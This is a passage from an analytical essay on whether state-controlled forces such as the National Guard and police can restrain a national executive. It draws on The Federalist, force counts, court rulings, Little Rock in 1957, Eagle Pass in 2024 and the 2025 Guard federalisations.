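# Federalism and separately controlled armed forces as a check on national executives

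## How separate state forces are meant to restrain a national executive

A federation is a country whose constitution divides power between a national government and member states, each with its own leaders and field of law. The United States, Germany, Brazil, India and Ethiopia are federations in which the states employ much of the police, and some of these states have commanded soldiers as well. These police and soldiers take orders from a governor or regional minister. The national executive, meaning the president, chancellor or prime minister and their agencies, ordinarily has no authority over them.

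Since the eighteenth century, writers on constitutions have regarded separate state forces as a protection against a national leader who tries to rule by force. National soldiers can also protect a country by refusing unlawful orders, but only as long as they have the courage to refuse. A separate chain of command should be more reliable, since a president could have the support of every general in the capital and still face armed people who never answered to him. It is still disputed whether this protection is more reliable or just depends on the courage of different people.

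### The argument of The Federalist

The classic case for separate state forces comes from *The Federalist*, the newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the proposed US Constitution. Opponents feared that the new national government would raise a standing army and use it against the states.

Hamilton accepted in *The Federalist 28* (1787) that a national government would sometimes need troops, because insurrections break out under every constitution and the militia, the part-time citizen soldiers of each state, cannot always put them down. He saw elections as the main security against misuse of the army. If elected representatives betrayed the voters, the people kept a right of self-defence, which he thought they could use much more effectively in a federation. Under a single government, citizens who resist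 a usurper have no organisation and must "rush tumultuously to arms, without concert, without system, without resource". In a federation, state legislatures would organise the resistance. They would notice a plot sooner than the public, already held civil power, and could write to one another and join forces. Distance would also help, because an army that subdued one state would have to leave it to fight the next, and the first would then rise again.

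Hamilton attached two conditions, that citizens understand their rights and are willing to defend them, and that the army stays small. He expected the army to stay small because the country could not afford a large one "for a long time to come". By the time it could, he reasoned, the population would have grown in proportion.

In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison described how state resistance would build gradually. If a national measure was unpopular, the people of a state might refuse to co-operate with national officers, the governor would disapprove, and the legislature would create obstacles. In a large state these would be serious impediments, and if several neighbouring states agreed, the national government "would hardly be willing to encounter" them. Only a general assault on the states' authority would lead to a "trial of force", which he expected every state to join.

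Madison then considered his opponents' worst case, a regular army as large as the country could support and wholly devoted to the national government. He wrote that no country could keep a standing army larger than one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 men. Opposing them would be a militia of nearly half a million, under officers whom the states had appointed, that outnumbered the army by roughly seventeen or twenty to one. He added that arms alone would not be enough, and that the decisive advantage was local governments that could "collect the national will, and direct the national force".

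*The Federalist 51* (1788) is the essay usually cited for the states' motives. Madison wanted each part of government to have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." An office-holder would defend the powers of the office because they were his own, so the system would not depend on his virtue. Dividing power first between two levels of government and then within each gave the people a "double security". No. 51 does not compare forces or describe a battle, but it gives a reason, missing from no. 46, why a governor of ordinary character would resist.

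### Madison's sum with current figures

Congress authorised 1,302,800 active-duty troops for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a brief on the annual defence bill. The data publisher USAFacts counted nearly 1.31 million serving in March 2025. The National Guard, a part-time force that governors normally command, is the nearest equivalent to Madison's militia. A companion brief from the same service lists 328,000 Guard soldiers and 106,300 airmen, or 434,300 in all.

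Police barely existed in 1788, so a modern count of federal and state forces has to include them. Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison (2026), in *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023*, counted 133,798 full-time national officers authorized to make arrests, carry firearms or both. The latest full Bureau of Justice Statistics census of state and local agencies, from 2018, found 787,565 full-time sworn officers.

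| Comparison | National side | State side | State personnel per national one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison's estimate, 1788 | 25,000–30,000 | about 500,000 | 17–20 |
| Active-duty troops against the National Guard | 1,302,800 | 434,300 | 0.33 |
| Troops and federal officers against the Guard and state and local police | 1,436,598 | 1,221,865 | 0.85 |
| The same, after the president takes over the whole Guard | 1,870,898 | 787,565 | 0.42 |
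| Federal officers against state and local police | 133,798 | 787,565 | 5.9 |

Today's active force of 1.3 million is about 0.4 per cent of some 340 million people, well under Madison's ceiling of one per cent. But state forces are now much smaller relative to the population. On Madison's figures the militia included one person in five or six, while the Guard includes about one in eight hundred. His companion premise, that Americans would never tolerate a powerful permanent military, held for about a century and a half, according to a commentary on *Federalist No. 46* published by the gun-rights scholar David Kopel.

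The figures overstate the states' strength in some ways. They leave out 330,600 national reservists and count a patrol officer with a pistol the same as an infantryman. Governors also do not command most of the police. In a 2020 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of general-purpose agencies, 473,102 of 708,153 sworn officers worked for local police departments, which answer to towns and cities. However, the figures overstate the national force available at home, because part of the active force is always abroad. The federal officer count predates a hiring drive at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the national deportation agency. ICE claimed 12,000 new officers, but NOTUS, in *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem's Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents*, found net growth of 5,368 employees in the government's personnel data. With either number, the ratio in the bottom row of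 the table stays above five to one.

An armed contest between the states and the national government now favours the national government, even before it takes control of any state soldiers. Madison thought the states would win such a contest easily. The states keep a large numerical lead only in ordinary policing.

### Who commands the National Guard

The Guard grew out of the colonial militias and can serve under either a governor or the president. Its members serve in one of three statuses. State active duty is typically for floods, fires and riots, and the governor commands while the state pays. Under Title 32 of the US Code, the collection of federal statutes, the governor still commands, but the federal government pays and sets the purpose, usually training. Under Title 10, the president commands and the federal government pays, as with any other soldier. Federalisation is the order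 that moves troops into Title 10 status.

Title 32 does not always keep Guard troops under their governors' control in practice. According to The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, eleven governors lent more than 4,000 Guard members to President Trump during the 2020 protests in Washington, D.C., over the objections of the city's mayor. The governors formally remained in command, but once the troops arrived the national government effectively chose where they went and what they did. Some legal scholars have since asked whether a president could send such troops into a state whose governor objects.

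The Constitution that Madison was defending already let the federal government take over state troops. Congress may provide for calling up the militia "to execute the laws of the Union, suppress insurrections, and repel invasions". *American Institutions Under Trump* (2025), by the French research institute IRIS, traces the National Guard's double allegiance to this clause. Madison did not allow for this power in *Federalist* no. 46, where he counted all half a million militiamen on the states' side.

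Two statutes now give the president most of that power at home. Under Section 12406 of Title 10, the president may call up as many Guard members as he considers necessary in three situations: a foreign nation has invaded or threatens to, there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or the president "is unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United ...". Orders go out "through the governors", but it is debatable whether a governor can do anything except pass them on. In June 2025, President Trump used the section to send 2,000 California Guard members to Los Angeles against the governor's wishes, and the courts had to decide what its wording allowed.

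The Insurrection Act is older and broader. Congress passed the first law on calling out the militia in 1792, the date The War Horse gives for the act, and extended the power to regular troops in 1807, the date IRIS gives. The current act lets the president use troops in three situations. The first is when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The second is when he "considers" that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The third is when violence or conspiracy obstructs federal law or deprives people of constitutional rights that the state fails to protect. The last two do not require a governor's consent. President Eisenhower used the act in 1957 to desegregate a school in Little Rock, Arkansas. As of June 2025, when The War Horse updated its account, the act had last been used during the Los Angeles riots of 1992.

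Joseph Nunn, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The War Horse that the act gives any president too much discretion. *Understanding the National Guard* (2025), by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, stresses that the act does not suspend the Constitution, impose martial law or free soldiers from other laws. These points are compatible because the act leaves the decision to send troops almost entirely to the president, while courts keep some say over what the troops then do.

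The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, by contrast, limits the domestic use of troops. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to wilfully use the national armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress, such as the Insurrection Act, expressly authorises it. The ban covers Guard members in federal service under Title 10 but not those under a governor's command, so federalisation gives a president control of the troops while removing most of their power to police. One weakness of the ban as a restraint on presidents is that the federal prosecutors who would bring the charge work for the president. Southern lawmakers pushed for the act after the army had policed the South during Reconstruction, and it helped clear the way for racial segregation.

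### Dual enlistment and Perpich

The Supreme Court's decision in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990) left governors little basis for claiming that state soldiers ultimately belong to the state. In the mid-1980s the governors of California and Maine refused to let their National Guard units train in Honduras, as a 1952 statute then allowed. Congress responded in 1986 with the Montgomery Amendment, which barred governors from withholding consent to training abroad because they objected to its location, purpose, type or schedule. Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued after his state's troops went to Honduras in 1987, arguing that the Constitution reserves the training of the militia to the states.

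In Perpich v. Department of Defense (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Minnesota's governor, who had challenged a federal law limiting governors' power to block National Guard training abroad. Since 1933, everyone who joins a state's National Guard has also joined the National Guard of the United States, a reserve of the national army or air force. Members called up on federal orders leave the state force for as long as the orders last. The Court therefore reasoned that Congress was training its own soldiers under its power to raise armies, and that the militia clause did not prevent this. Justice John Paul Stevens compared Guard members to people with three hats, civilian, state and national, who wear only one at a time. The president decides when to call members into federal service, within the limits that Congress sets.

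A state that wants troops beyond the president's control can maintain a state defense force. Section 109 of Title 32 lets a state keep one alongside its National Guard, at its own expense, and provides that it "may not be called, ordered, or drafted into the armed forces". About twenty states and Puerto Rico have one. Estimates of their combined strength usually fall between 10,000 and 20,000, and the higher figure is about 1.5 per cent of the active-duty military. Most members are part-time volunteers who help in disasters, and many never carry a weapon on duty. Their legal protection is also less complete than the statute suggests. In a footnote to *Perpich*, the Supreme Court observed that the Insurrection Act refers to "the militia" separately from "the armed forces", so a president might be able to call up these units under that Act, though none has tried.

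### Why Washington cannot draft the police

The law favours the states much more on policing. The Brady Act of 1993 required local chief law-enforcement officers to make background checks on handgun buyers until a national computer system was ready. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, challenged this requirement. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress may not order state or local officers to carry out a federal programme. The Court had applied this anti-commandeering rule to state legislatures in 1992. Justice Antonin Scalia quoted Madison's "double security" and warned that national power would grow immeasurably if Washington could force the police of fifty states to serve it at no cost to itself.

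Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020), in *Federalism for the Worst Case*, build the best modern version of the argument on this rule. Their concern is backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government, rather than the use of military force. Leaders who have done this abroad targeted courts, prosecutors, police and election offices. In the United States, states and localities run most of these institutions, and the president cannot appoint or dismiss their officials, even in an emergency. Landau and colleagues argue that this would slow a determined president with support in Congress, perhaps long enough for the opposition to regroup or for him to lose an election, but they do not claim it would stop him. They also acknowledge a drawback, which is that the same independence protected the Southern states while they repressed their Black citizens.

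The rule forbids orders but allows payment and persuasion. Congress may attach conditions to its grants. According to the Kopel commentary, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 ended formal Southern resistance by cutting off federal education money to segregated schools, after a few deployments of troops had failed to end it. States may also volunteer. Under 287(g) agreements, ICE gives state and local officers immigration enforcement powers. Lyons (2026), testifying to Congress for the agency, reported a 1,075 per cent increase in these agreements since January 2025.

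### Non-cooperation and counterforce

Madison's two kinds of resistance are non-cooperation and counterforce. In non-cooperation, a state declines to provide its officers, data, buildings or money to the national government. In counterforce, the state's armed personnel physically oppose the national executive's personnel, or deter them by being ready to do so.

Non-cooperation relies on the states' strength in law enforcement, where the table shows their greatest advantage. State and local agencies account for about 90 per cent of law-enforcement staff, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding Federal Law Enforcement in the United States Part 1*, and only 9 per cent of federal officers, about 12,000 people, have patrol or police response as their main job. A president who wants to police a large city without local help has to bring in soldiers or officers trained for something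 else. Non-cooperation is also lawful and requires very little courage from the people who carry it out. But it only withholds help, which a national government can do without if it has enough people or machines of its own.

Counterforce could in principle stop national agents, but it puts state officers at risk of prosecution and death and invites the president to invoke the Insurrection Act. Given current force sizes, a state would also probably lose. The value of counterforce therefore lies mostly in deterrence, as it did for Madison, who argued that only madness could drive a national government to attack thirteen states at once.

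A second distinction, independent of the first, is between compliance-dependent and self-enforcing checks. Compliance-dependent checks work only if particular people refuse, or agree, to do something at the decisive moment. Self-enforcing checks hold because no officeholder would gain by breaking them. Madison's calculation was meant to show a self-enforcing check, in which a president would see that he would lose a fight and so never start one. But it assumes that the militia turns out and fights. If the president expects half the governors to stand aside, the deterrent shrinks by more than half, because the governors who would have resisted now have less reason to. Formal models of coordination among states make this dependence on expectations precise.

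This raises the objection that governors, sheriffs and state troopers are individuals too. A trooper who will not block a federal convoy may be making the same calculation about pension, prison and family as a colonel who will not disobey the president. On this view, federalism has only moved the choice from national officers to state ones, and the check depends on individual compliance as much as ever.

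The defenders have a partial reply. A president does not promote or dismiss state officials, so they risk less by refusing. There are also many of them, and if ten governors each had an even chance of giving way and decided independently, the chance that all ten would give way would be less than one in a thousand. The law also puts the burden of action on the national government, which gets no help from state officials if they do nothing.

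That reply is weakest where it assumes that governors are independent of the president. Madison expected every state to "espouse the common cause", but governors now belong to national parties, and the ambitions of a governor from the president's party depend on the White House. In 2025, as IRIS notes, six states with Republican governors sent Guard units to Washington, just as eleven states had done in 2020. A governor's ambition does not check the president's when both want the same thing. The calculation about ten governors then becomes a calculation about one party, which may want to please a candidate.

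### Four questions to ask of any state force

Statutes and troop numbers cannot show how much of the restraint in a given confrontation came from the institutional structure and how much from the people involved. Four questions help separate the two, and they apply to both Arkansas in 1957 and Prussia in 1932.

1. Who commands the force? The formal answer can mislead, as it did in Washington in 2020, when governors held command and the national government directed the work.
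2. Who may lawfully take it over? A force that the president can federalise by signing an order restrains him only until he signs, unless something makes the signature costly.
3. Who pays for it and supplies it? Madison wrote in no. 51 that an official who depends on another branch for his salary is independent in name only. He meant judges and presidents, but the point carries over. Nordhaus (2026), in *2027 Posture Statement*, the testimony of the Guard's most senior general, mentions that governors use federal helicopters and vehicles even on state active duty.
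4. Whose obedience decided the outcome? If another person in the same post could easily have chosen differently and reversed the result, the check was compliance-dependent, whatever the constitution provided.

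## Governors who used the Guard against Washington: Little Rock 1957 and Eagle Pass 2024

Since the Second World War, two governors have used National Guard troops to block federal policy by force. In 1957 Orval Faubus of Arkansas used them to keep nine Black pupils out of a white high school, and in January 2024 Greg Abbott of Texas used them to keep the federal Border Patrol out of a riverside park. The Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, knew of no governor who had done anything similar in between.

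Faubus backed down in less than three weeks and then lost command of his troops. Abbott still commanded his when the presidency changed hands a year later. The president had essentially the same legal power to take over the Guard in both cases.

### Little Rock, 1957

In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Arkansas seemed an unlikely place for a confrontation over the ruling. According to the National Archives' *Executive Order 10730*, seven of the state's eight universities had already desegregated, and the Little Rock school board had voted unanimously to admit Black pupils gradually, starting with Central High School in September 1957.

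On 2 September, the night before term began, Faubus sent the Guard to the school, saying he feared violence. By morning 270 guardsmen ringed the building with unloaded rifles and ammunition close by. A federal judge, Ronald Davies, told the school board to admit the pupils at once. Faubus responded by ordering the Guard to turn Black pupils away from white schools, although nobody had reported a racial incident in the city. On 4 September guardsmen refused entry to all nine, including Elizabeth Eckford, a fifteen-year-old who had walked alone through a hostile crowd of about 300. The fullest account of these events is the US Army's official history, *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1945–1992* (Scheips 2005).

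Washington first went through the courts. The FBI investigated and found no real evidence of impending violence, and an assistant attorney general called the deployment "a hoax perpetrated for political reasons". Davies summoned Faubus and two Guard officers to a hearing on 20 September. Before the hearing, Eisenhower met Faubus and urged him to keep the soldiers at the school but order them to protect the pupils. Faubus seemed to agree but did not change the orders. After the hearing, Davies issued an injunction forbidding the governor and the officers to obstruct the pupils any further, and Faubus withdrew the Guard.

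State troops had blocked the school for eighteen days, but they left before Eisenhower sent any federal soldiers. He sent them because of the mob that gathered after the Guard left. On Monday 23 September about 1,000 people gathered outside Central High. City police got the pupils in unseen, but officials sent them home around noon for their own safety. That day Eisenhower issued a proclamation under the Insurrection Act commanding those who were obstructing the court's orders to disperse. On 24 September he signed the executive order that allowed the defence secretary to federalise the Arkansas Guard and use regular troops.

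The defence secretary called up the entire Arkansas Guard because the president wanted all of it removed from Faubus's control. The National Guard's *Federalizations of the Guard for Domestic Missions through 2025*, a short official history, gives the number called up as 9,873. The Air Force flew in about 1,000 paratroopers of the 101st Airborne Division from Kentucky, finishing less than ten hours after the first alert.

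The Army had prepared in case guardsmen disobeyed. In mid-September its chief of staff ordered a survey of opinion in the Arkansas Guard. It indicated that 80 per cent would answer a federal call if they did not have to enforce the court's order, 75 per cent if they did, and 65 per cent if they had to oppose other state forces such as the police. Doubts about whether guardsmen would obey were a main reason for sending paratroopers.

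Faubus refused to pass on the federal call-up of the Guard. General Sherman Clinger, the state's senior Guard officer, hesitated and then issued the order himself by radio, television and telephone. General Edwin Walker, the federal commander in Little Rock, already had instructions to summon the guardsmen directly if Clinger refused. Of the 1,586 members of the units that Walker ordered to a camp near the city, 1,240 (78 per cent) reported at once.

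Paratroopers walked the nine pupils into school on 25 September. Within a week the Arkansas Guard, which had kept them out, was guarding them inside the building. These were not necessarily the same men, since Eisenhower had wanted guardsmen from outside Little Rock to avoid setting "brother against brother". At first the guardsmen did little while a group of white pupils shoved, kicked and tripped the Black pupils, and on 3 October Walker put the paratroopers back in the corridors. The last paratroopers left the city in late November, and about 900 guardsmen stayed until 29 May 1958. Scheips thinks the guardsmen often performed excellently under their orders, although some of them sympathised with the segregationists and had to put up with insults from the crowd.

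Walker carried out his orders in Little Rock, though he disagreed with them more than most of his men did. The editor of the *Arkansas Gazette* recalled that over lunch Walker handed him tracts about a Communist conspiracy in the US government and complained that his duty required him to help the Communists against segregation.

Faubus had more success with non-cooperation than with soldiers. Local police declined to escort the pupils, and a municipal judge freed thirteen white defendants charged with violence. Federal prosecutors brought no cases to trial. The Army wanted to leave but could not be sure that anyone in Arkansas would protect the pupils if it did. In September 1958, a few months after the last guardsmen had gone, Faubus closed the city's public high schools for the whole school year.

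### Alabama, 1963

President Kennedy used the same power against Governor George Wallace of Alabama, and this time the confrontation ended in an afternoon. On 11 June 1963 Wallace stood in a doorway at the University of Alabama to stop Black students from enrolling. Kennedy federalised the Alabama Guard, 16,463 people by the National Guard's count. General Henry Graham of the Guard then told Wallace it was his "sad duty" to inform him of the takeover and asked him to stand aside so the court's order could go ahead, and Wallace left the campus.

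That morning Graham had been an officer in Wallace's Guard. Because Kennedy changed Graham's chain of command, he could send an Alabamian rather than paratroopers to remove the governor. Wallace may have wanted a public defeat more than a fight, so the episode is weak evidence of how a governor determined to resist would behave.

### Eagle Pass, 2024

Abbott's troops were part of Operation Lone Star, Texas's own border-enforcement programme. They served on state active duty under his command, as a speaker at Brookings (2024) noted. On the night of 10 January 2024, guardsmen and state troopers took over Shelby Park, 47 acres beside the Rio Grande in Eagle Pass, and closed it off with fencing and razor wire. The Texas Tribune (2024), citing a Justice Department court filing, reported that they also shut Border Patrol agents out of a 2.5-mile stretch of the river.

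The mayor of Eagle Pass said that Texas had acted against the city's wishes, according to *Texas National Guard blocking Border Patrol agents from accessing stretch of border* (Garcia and Villarreal, 2024). The federal government also alleged that guardsmen had used a military Humvee to keep agents off an access road (Los Angeles Times, *Biden administration asks Supreme Court to stop Texas from blocking border agent*, 2024). Abbott replied that Texas could control access to any place in the state. The Washington Free Beacon quoted a sworn statement in which a federal border official said a Texas official had told him that the Guard would turn away the Border Patrol and any Defense Department personnel supporting it.

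The Supreme Court was already considering a related dispute over the wire that Texas had laid along the river. A lower court had stopped Border Patrol agents from cutting it, and on 22 January the justices lifted that ban by five votes to four. The Texas Tribune's *Texas’ border standoff with feds continues, despite U.S. Supreme Court order* (2024) explains that little changed on the ground because the justices gave no reasons and their order did not require Texas to remove the wire or let agents into the park. Texas kept laying wire, and some Republican lawmakers urged it to defy the Court.

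Two days later Abbott declared that Texas was under invasion and had a constitutional right to defend itself. Every other Republican governor except Vermont's, 25 in all, signed a statement supporting him. Some Texas Democrats urged Biden to federalise the state's Guard, as Eisenhower had done in Arkansas. Biden did not, and the lawsuits continued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Texas in the dispute over the wire.

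The standoff ended because Donald Trump, who agreed with Abbott about the border, won the presidential election. By May 2025 the Texas Guard had an agreement with the new administration, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. The president had gained the help of Texas soldiers without taking command of them. Abbott had defended states' rights in a 92-page essay in 2016, but he later supported Trump's use of the Guard in other states, according to The Texas Tribune.

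### Why Faubus gave way and Abbott did not

The courts gave Faubus much less room than Abbott. Davies's injunction named the governor and his officers and forbade what they were doing, so keeping the Guard at the school would have put them in contempt of court. Similar confrontations in the 1930s had also ended in court. According to the National Guard, at least five governors used their troops to block the industrial programmes of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression, and the federal government won each time. At Eagle Pass, no judge had ordered Texas to leave the park, so Abbott could keep his soldiers there and still claim to be obeying the Supreme Court.

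Biden also had less to lose from delay than Eisenhower did. In Little Rock, nine children were missing school every day despite a judge's order that they be in class, and Eisenhower told a hostile senator that inaction would amount to accepting anarchy. Shelby Park covers very little of the almost 2,000-mile border, and agents could work elsewhere. Texas also wanted fewer people to cross, so the federal government could hardly claim that the state was attacking the purpose of federal law.

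Signing the order would also have been politically riskier for Biden than it was for Eisenhower. Eisenhower was in his second term and could not run again, while Biden was seeking re-election in a year when immigration was one of his weakest subjects. About half the country's governors had also publicly backed Texas. Federalising the Guard would still have left state troopers in the park, because a president cannot federalise them. Biden would have had to send federal agents or soldiers to remove them on camera.

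This suggests that Abbott's soldiers held the park by making their removal more politically damaging than Biden would accept, not by being strong enough to keep the federal government out. A president who cared less about that damage, or who had a clear court order to enforce, could have taken control of the Texas Guard as quickly as Eisenhower took control of the Arkansas Guard.

### How former officials played out such clashes

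In May 2024, while the Eagle Pass dispute was still in court, CNAS ran two exercises on disagreements between governors and presidents. According to Carrie Cordero's CNAS report *Stress-Testing State Power* (2024), the players included former agency heads and general counsels, a former member of Congress, and former senior National Guard leaders. They played assigned roles in fictional events set in October 2024, a month before the election, and weighed constitutional, legal and policy arguments before making decisions. Each governor in the exercises belonged to the same party as the state's real governor.

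In the first exercise, a Republican governor of Texas sent the Guard to deal with protests, and a Democratic president disagreed (CNAS, 2025). The second involved a Democratic governor of California and a possible ban on a social media platform that a foreign power was using to influence the election. CNAS (2024) found that the dispute in both exercises tended to escalate and then turn into long litigation, which delayed any effective response to the original threat. One recommendation was to review the uniforms of the Guard and the police. Guard members wear the Army's uniform whether they answer to a governor or to the president, so people on the street may not know whose orders a soldier is following.

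The Shelby Park dispute did lead to roughly the long litigation the exercises produced, which gives the finding some support. But the choice of players probably made the exercises calmer than a real clash. Cordero notes that many participants had served in non-political posts and shared an understanding of how government works when it serves the public. Such people usually turn to lawyers before they send troops. Faubus, by contrast, went on television and gained politically from defying Washington.

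A harsher result came from the University of Pennsylvania, where more than thirty retired military leaders, officials and security experts met for two exercises in September and October 2024, one of them about unrest on Inauguration Day. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After Action Report on Civil Unrest* (2024) covers both. According to Futurism's *Brother Against Brother*, the president in the Pennsylvania scenario tried to federalise the state's Guard, the governor resisted, and some guardsmen sided with the governor. The president then ordered regular troops to Philadelphia, and they fought the state's forces. The centre's director, Claire Finkelstein, said none of the participants thought the scenario unrealistic.

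The organisers had assumed, however, that the courts would be largely ineffective, whereas in 1957 a court order made Faubus withdraw his soldiers. The Arkansas Guard also mostly obeyed when Washington federalised it, even though many of its members disliked the mission. Neither fact rules out the Philadelphia outcome. The Arkansas guardsmen were enforcing a judge's order, and soldiers might behave differently if their governor and judges both told them that the president was breaking the law, but this has been tested only in an exercise.

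### The objection that federalism sheltered racial oppression

Little Rock is a difficult case for the view that state forces protect liberty, because the governor used his soldiers to deny children a constitutional right and the national executive protected it. The political scientist William Riker drew a general conclusion in 1964: "if in the United States one disapproves of racism, one should disapprove of federalism." For most of a century, Southern states had used their control of police, courts and elections to keep Black citizens from voting and to enforce segregation, while the division of powers limited national intervention.

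*Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (2024), a study of democracies since 1974, accepts this history and agrees that undemocratic states can spread their methods into national politics. But it argues that in many countries the threat to democracy has shifted since the early 2000s to elected national leaders. The independence that lets a state oppress its own people can also let it obstruct a national autocrat, but only if states control important functions such as policing and elections, and the leader's opponents govern enough of those states.

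I think the reply succeeds against Riker's strongest claim, which was that an opponent of racism has no reason to value federalism.

But the reply does not establish which causes the states will defend, because a governor with soldiers and ambition can resist a good federal order as easily as a bad one.

Courts can sometimes distinguish justified resistance by a governor from unjustified resistance. Faubus was defying a judge, and a governor who resisted an unlawful presidential order might have the judges on his side. But courts are an imperfect safeguard, since the Supreme Court itself accepted segregation from 1896 until 1954. The president's power to take control of a state's Guard poses a harder problem. Eisenhower needed it to get nine pupils into school, but a president intent on breaking the law could use it to disarm the governors who opposed him. Congress could narrow the power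 to protect those governors, but that would also protect governors who defy the law as Faubus did.

### The four questions in Arkansas and Texas

1. Who commands the force? The governor commanded it at the start in both states. Faubus lost command on 24 September 1957, and Abbott never did.
2. Who may lawfully take it over? The president may, under the Insurrection Act and without the governor's consent. Faubus's refusal to forward the order made no difference.
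3. Who pays for it and supplies it? The Army largely trains, equips and finances the Army National Guard even while governors command it, as Scheips notes. Keeping the Arkansas Guard in federal service cost Washington an estimated $79,000 a day. Texas paid the wages of its soldiers at Eagle Pass, because they were on state active duty.
4. Whose obedience decided the outcome? In Arkansas, Faubus obeyed the injunction and Clinger obeyed the president, but neither was indispensable once Eisenhower had decided to act, since Walker could issue the call and the paratroopers were on their way. In Texas the guardsmen obeyed Abbott, and the outcome turned on Biden's decision to leave them under his command. Nobody found out whether they would have obeyed Biden.

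## Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, 2025–2026: taking the Guard from unwilling governors

On 7 June 2025 President Trump took command of part of California's National Guard against Governor Gavin Newsom's wishes. By October he had done the same in Oregon and Illinois, and had sent Texas and California guardsmen into states that did not want them. Trump relied on Section 12406, a statute that the Supreme Court had never interpreted and that is narrower than the Insurrection Act, which Eisenhower had used at Little Rock. The three states sued but did not try to block the troops with forces of their own. At the end of December, after losing in the Supreme Court, Trump announced he was withdrawing the troops.

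### Three call-ups in four months

ICE began raids across Los Angeles on 6 June 2025. Protesters threw lumps of concrete at federal officers that evening and used large dumpsters as a battering ram against the garage of a federal building. The next day Trump signed a memorandum calling up at least 2,000 guardsmen to protect federal staff and property. The memorandum named no city or state. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called up 2,000 California guardsmen for 60 days that night and another 2,000 on 9 June.

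The best chronology of what followed is in *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), by Charles Breyer, the trial judge in Newsom's lawsuit. From mid-June the immigration protests in Los Angeles often drew only a few dozen people, and the city's police managed them without the Guard. Hegseth sent most of the guardsmen home over the summer and handwrote "Thanks Gavin!" on one of the release memos. But on 5 August, the day before the first call-up expired, the Pentagon called up 300 California guardsmen for another 90 days. In October Hegseth extended their service to February 2026.

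The administration also began to use California's guardsmen outside the state. On 28 September, after Oregon's governor declined to mobilise her state's Guard, Hegseth called up 200 Oregon guardsmen, citing the June memorandum as his authority. On 4 October a federal judge blocked that deployment, and Hegseth called up 300 Illinois guardsmen. The next day the administration sent 200 of the remaining Californians to Oregon and federalised 400 Texas guardsmen for Portland and other cities. Texans followed the Illinois guardsmen to the Chicago area, and fourteen Californians then travelled from Oregon to Illinois to train the guardsmen there.

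Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had agreed to the use of his troops. The president could have federalised them without his agreement, but a governor who loses his troops is the obvious person to challenge the order. Because Abbott did not object, the challenge had to come from the states where the Texans were going. Breyer wrote that by moving guardsmen between states the administration was "effectively creating a national police force made up of state troops". Hamilton had expected the states to join forces against a usurping national government, but here one state's soldiers helped the national government in another state.

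| City | Guardsmen called up or sent | First order blocking them | First ruling on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 4,000 Californians, June 2025 | 12 June | Suspended the block, 19 June |
| Portland | 200 Oregonians, 28 September; Californians and Texans in October | 4 October, widened 5 October | Suspended the first order, 20 October; a larger panel later vacated the suspension |
| Chicago | 300 Illinoisans, 4 October; Texans from 5 October | 10 October | Kept the ban on deployment, 16 October |

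### Breyer's first ruling and the case of Jacob Mott

Trump relied on two of the conditions in Section 12406: a rebellion or the danger of one, and being "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. On 12 June 2025 Breyer ruled that neither condition was met. He reasoned that a president who meets obstacles or risks in enforcing the law is not "unable" to enforce it. He also found that Hegseth had not issued the order "through the governor", as the statute requires, but had sent it to the adjutant general, the senior officer of the state's Guard. Breyer ordered the administration to return the troops to Newsom.

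The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the trial judge's order while it considered the case, and a week later a unanimous panel of three judges extended the suspension. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), the panel rejected the government's main argument, that no court may review a president's decision to federalise the Guard. Congress had listed conditions for doing so, and the panel held that judges could review whether one of them existed but had to defer heavily to the president's view. It was enough that his decision reflected "a colorable assessment of the facts and law" within a "range of honest judgment".

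The panel based this deference on *Martin v. Mott* (1827), applying to a governor a rule that the Supreme Court had made for disobedient militiamen. Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, ignored President Madison's call to federal service in the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him, and when the authorities seized his property to collect the fine, he sued to get it back, arguing that the call had been unlawful. The Court ruled against him. It reasoned that the president could not rely on anyone to come if every officer and militiaman could judge for himself whether an emergency existed, so the decision belonged to the president alone and was "conclusive upon all other persons". California replied that the case concerned a foreign invasion and military discipline, neither of which was at issue in Los Angeles. The panel acknowledged the difference but thought most of the reasoning still applied,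 and noted that only the Supreme Court could overrule its own precedent.

With that much deference, the panel found the government's evidence sufficient. It held that "unable" does not mean totally prevented, because otherwise a president could not call the Guard against a violent mob as long as officers managed a few arrests. Minor interference was not enough either, because the third condition would then make the conditions about invasion and rebellion redundant. The attacks of 6 and 7 June fell between these extremes. California law lets the adjutant general issue orders in the governor's name, so sending the order to that officer had probably satisfied the statute.

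On 22 October 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) before a larger panel, over a dissent by Judge Ronald Gould. Breyer would have returned the troops to state control within a week of their call-up, but some remained under federal command for almost seven months.

### Different judges in Portland and Chicago

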